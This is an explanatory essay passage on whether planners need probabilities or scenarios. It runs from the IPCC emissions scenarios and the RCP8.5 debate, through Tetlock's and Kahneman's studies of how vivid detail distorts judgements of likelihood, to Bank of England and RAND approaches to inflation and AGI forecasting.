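In 2001, climate scientists argued publicly about whether planners need probabilities. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Six models had converted a few storylines about population, economic growth and technology into figures. The IPCC held that the scenarios together covered the current range of uncertainty about future emissions, but it gave none of them a probability.

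The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC's projections for 2100 ran from 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming. An official deciding how high to build a sea wall would respond very differently to a 1% chance of the upper figure than to a 30% chance. If the experts decline to give a probability, the official, who knows less than they do, has to guess it.

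Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped develop the emissions scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Emissions in 2100 depend on choices people have not yet made, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often each path occurs. Population, income and technology also affect one another, so an analyst cannot simply give each a separate distribution and combine them. In their view, probabilities based on expert opinion would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

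Which side is right depends a good deal on who is deciding. A government choosing a carbon tax cannot use an emissions forecast that already includes a guess about its own choice. It needs to compare emissions with and without the tax. A port authority has no influence over world emissions, so it can treat governments' decisions as one more uncertainty and reasonably ask for probabilities. One set of scenarios had to serve both. In *Useful global-change scenarios*, Parson (2008) attributes the weak connection between climate scenarios and decisions to the large number and variety of users.

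There is a better technical argument against attaching probabilities to such scenarios, although opponents of the practice did not use it. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values*, a Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making background note for a 2013 workshop, points out that a scenario is a single line through a space of possible values. The chance that emissions will follow any exact line is zero, like the chance that a person is exactly 1.8 metres tall. A range of values can have a probability, so an expert can say how likely emissions in 2100 are to fall between two levels, but not how likely one of the 40 paths is.

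Van Vuuren and colleagues (2008) sought a compromise by combining storylines with probabilities. They valued storylines because a connected account of how the world develops forces modellers and users to think more creatively. Within each storyline, they gave probability distributions to the main inputs and calculated a distribution for emissions, which shows how uncertain emissions would be if that storyline came true. This answers part of Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection, since inputs can be related differently in each storyline. The method leaves users to decide how likely each storyline is, so the port authority would still have to supply the weights that matter most to it.

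### A scenario that people took for a forecast

The IPCC kept the 2000 scenarios for its fourth assessment but used a new set of pathways for its fifth. Their designers started with radiative forcing, the extra energy that the atmosphere traps, measured in watts per square metre. The best estimate of forcing in 2011 was 2.3. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, reaches about 8.5 in 2100, and the highest and lowest pathways were meant to span the full plausible range.

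Many researchers nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which made it sound like the most likely future without new policies. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, traced its emissions to an enormous expansion in coal use. They argued that this expansion was based on estimates of how much coal is in the ground, which are a poor guide to how much anyone would pay to dig up. They concluded that RCP8.5 was exceptionally unlikely and should not be a benchmark for policy studies.

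In its 2021 report, the IPCC still attached no likelihoods to the scenarios it used, but it acknowledged that researchers considered emissions as high as RCP8.5 improbable, given recent changes in the energy sector. The group designing the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which van Vuuren leads, also judged that such high emissions had become implausible. Climate scientists have therefore moved some way towards Schneider's position, since they are willing to call an extreme path unlikely, but they still assign no probabilities to the other scenarios.

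People assumed probabilities even when scenario developers refused to give them. According to the workshop note, many users drop the cautionary language that comes with a projection and treat it as a prediction. An early statement that RCP8.5 had, say, a 5% chance of being exceeded could have been disputed, but would have made the phrase "business as usual" much harder to defend. RCP8.5 was still useful for stress-testing plans, however unlikely it was.

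### What detail does to judgements of likelihood

In 2008 M. Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that storylines without probabilities make people more overconfident about the future, although planners use them to reduce overconfidence. The more detail a story contains, the more probable it seems to most readers, and the harder they find it to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Morgan and Keith drew on laboratory research about how people judge uncertain events and had not run an experiment on planners.

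In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting congress about the coming year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and the other judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension occurs whenever both do. The invasion made the suspension easier to picture by supplying a reason for it.

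In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people account for possibilities that a list leaves out. They showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a shorter diagram, which left out three groups of causes to which the first participants had attributed a total of 39%. The share for "all other problems" should then have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

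Both effects could distort a reader's view of AI progress. A vivid account of AI systems automating AI research may make that route to fast growth seem more likely than it is. She may also forget other routes, such as a large increase in computing power, so her overall probability of fast growth could end up too high or too low. Because the bias from a scenario set isn't constant, she can't correct it by adding or subtracting a few points.

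To test scenario exercises, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts in politics imagine a range of detailed futures for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the alternatives added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts' forecasts became less accurate because they had raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

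When the exercise was about their own specialty, the experts who suffered most were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one grand theory. Foxes were the better forecasters in his other research, but here experts with one strong theory did better because they dismissed the odder stories.

Probabilities that add up to more than 100% can change a decision. Suppose a planner finishes a scenario exercise giving fast growth a 40% chance, but her estimates for all the scenarios, including fast growth, total 158%. If preparing for fast growth is worthwhile only when its chance is above 30%, she would prepare. Dividing each estimate by 1.58 makes the total 100% and lowers fast growth to about 25%, so she would not prepare. This correction is rough, because it restores her earlier estimates only if the exercise inflated them all by the same proportion, and it probably inflated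 those for vivid futures more than those for dull ones.

Exercises about the past can have a similar effect. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with a strong theory of world politics tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Working through a specific "what if" could surprise many of these experts. But the more effort they put into alternative histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. Imagining alternatives can therefore improve the judgment of someone who is too sure of one story but worsen the judgment of someone already open to several.

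Defenders of scenarios have some good replies. Tetlock asked for probabilities after the storytelling, a step that planners in Wack's tradition avoid. A UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) paper lists the aims of scenario thinking as better protective decisions, better proactive decisions and consensus-building, and a forecasting score measures none of these directly. The score also doesn't reflect how close the Canadian case was, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. And people can learn to avoid the arithmetical error of giving mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability above one. Tetlock and his colleagues later warned against it in the scenario lessons they gave volunteers for a forecasting tournament.

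Asking people for probabilities does not prevent overconfidence either. The workshop note summarises laboratory studies in which people gave probability distributions for facts such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 5% to 50% of the time, depending on the study, rather than the expected 2%. Their middle 50% ranges usually contained only 20% to 40% of the true values. The note also asks whether Morgan and Keith's worries about scenarios are overblown. The experiments cannot settle that, because none followed an organisation over several years to see whether it made better decisions with scenarios, probabilities or both.

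### The Bank of England drops its fans

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts in 1996. A fan chart shows a central path surrounded by shaded bands that widen with time. The Bank drew the bands so that inflation should stay inside them nine times out of ten. After the Bank failed to foresee the inflation that passed 11% in 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the United States Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations and conveyed little to the public that the Bank could not say more directly.

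A fan chart shows how wrong the forecast might be, but not what would make it wrong or how the Bank would respond. A scenario in which wages keep rising quickly can show both. In November 2024 the Bank's rate-setting committee organised its discussion around three cases for how long high inflation would persist. Its May 2025 report set out two illustrative scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation, without giving a probability for either.

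This change makes the forecasts harder to evaluate, because nobody can score a scenario if its conditions never arise. Anyone could check the earlier fan charts by counting how often inflation stayed inside them.

The committee also has to choose a single interest rate, and weights are harder to avoid here than in the preparation example. Suppose the best rate is 3% in one scenario and 5% in another, and the harm from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error. The rate with the lowest expected harm is then the probability-weighted average of the two. Equal weights give 4%, while a weight of 80% on the first scenario gives 3.4%. The best rate moves with every change in the weights, whereas a yes-or-no decision changes only when the probability crosses a threshold. Committee members who publish no probabilities must still have something like them in mind when they vote, unless they use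 another rule such as minimax regret, which gives 4% however likely either scenario is.

Other economists wanted the Bank to change more. Hynes, Armstrong and Kirman (2025), in *Forecasting and Policy When “We Simply Do Not Know”*, responded to the review by asking for several kinds of model instead of a single framework. They included agent-based models, which simulate many separate households and firms whose combined actions produce the behaviour of the economy. They say such models already perform at least as well as conventional ones, despite receiving far less money. Their proposal addresses a weakness of relying on one model, which is that its scenarios all share the same structure, however different their inputs are.

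### RAND's advice on AGI

RAND, where Kahn had developed scenarios for nuclear war, gave similar advice about AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues tell policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". They note that defence planners look for futures that are plausible, serious and in need of preparation, and prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. (Three AI systems did the primary drafting, while researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised.)

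They also complain that most forecasts leave out what the reader can do. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns very little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would shift under a different investment or diplomatic policy. This is a fair criticism of unconditional averages, though the answer to a conditional question can also be a probability.

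Sarma and colleagues consider the argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. They accept that unsafe systems or the loss of a technological lead could do severe harm. But they add that premature rules also do harm that is harder to see, such as burdening small companies and keeping some research from ever starting. They warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any level of precaution. In the preparation example, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the probability threshold for spending 10 from 10% to 1%, which shifts the argument from the probability to the size of the loss.

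Their solution is to sort policies by how much each depends on timing. Technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. A government can base support for workers on measured effects on jobs, if it has already built the necessary programmes. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, and plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. This last recommendation is close to a worst-case rule, but it requires deciding which timelines are plausible, which is partly a judgement of probability.

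They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should prompt a reassessment, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own. Waiting for such a signal can bring forecasters back into agreement. Suppose the planner who can prepare now for 30 can instead wait for a sign of fast growth and then prepare in a hurry for 40. If the sign never gives a false alarm and she always acts in time, her expected cost is 40p, where p is the probability of fast growth. That is 10.8 if p is 27% and 14.4 if p is 36%. If she acts in time in only half the cases, her expected cost is 70p, or about 19 and 25. In both cases, and under both weightings, waiting has a lower expected cost than preparing now or never preparing.

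The weakness of waiting is that she might not act in time. Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on automatic trip wires, because AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. For the forecaster who puts the probability at 36%, waiting is better than preparing now only if the chance of acting in time is above about 28%. An agency that has never practised its response may well have a lower chance than that.

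RAND also tries to give officials this practice. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, in which participants respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. On one platform, according to RAND's Rich Girven, researchers ran 52 two-hour sessions drawn from nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. Player hours measure participation and are not evidence that the players later responded to real events faster or better.

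*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, applies the preference for robust plans to national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to give priority to avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options open, which they present as an alternative to both winning the race and restricting progress. A government with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend guarding against each kind of disaster, and two officials who agree on the strategy could divide the money very differently because they expect different futures.

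### Putting numbers on described futures

The Forecasting Research Institute combines scenarios with probabilities. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys several hundred specialists, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid scenario, AI systems outperform any human software engineer and finish years of research in days or weeks. In 2025 results, the experts on average gave rapid progress a probability of about 23% and slow progress about 28%, leaving about half for moderate progress.

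The institute avoids the problem of exact paths by asking panellists which of the three descriptions will fit best. Each description then covers a range of possible futures, and the three probabilities can add up to 100%. Panellists have to divide that 100% between the descriptions, which also reduces the risk of a total like Tetlock's 158%.

The vivid details could still influence the panellists. One who finds the software engineer easy to picture may give rapid progress too much weight, as the analysts of 1982 did with the invasion of Poland. The institute could test this by giving half the panel shorter descriptions of the same three levels and comparing the answers.

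The outcome also depends on judgement, because the question is which description the panel's members will choose at the end of 2030. If AI systems by then outperform every programmer but have barely sped up medical research, reasonable people could disagree about whether progress was moderate or rapid. A threshold on METR's time horizon would be easier to check, but an employment ministry or a hospital would learn much less from it about what to prepare for.

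A planner also cannot use the panel's 23% directly in the preparation example. That example defined fast growth as success on one-month tasks by the end of 2027, which could happen in a world the panel would later call moderate. She would first have to estimate what each described future would cost her organisation, with and without preparation.
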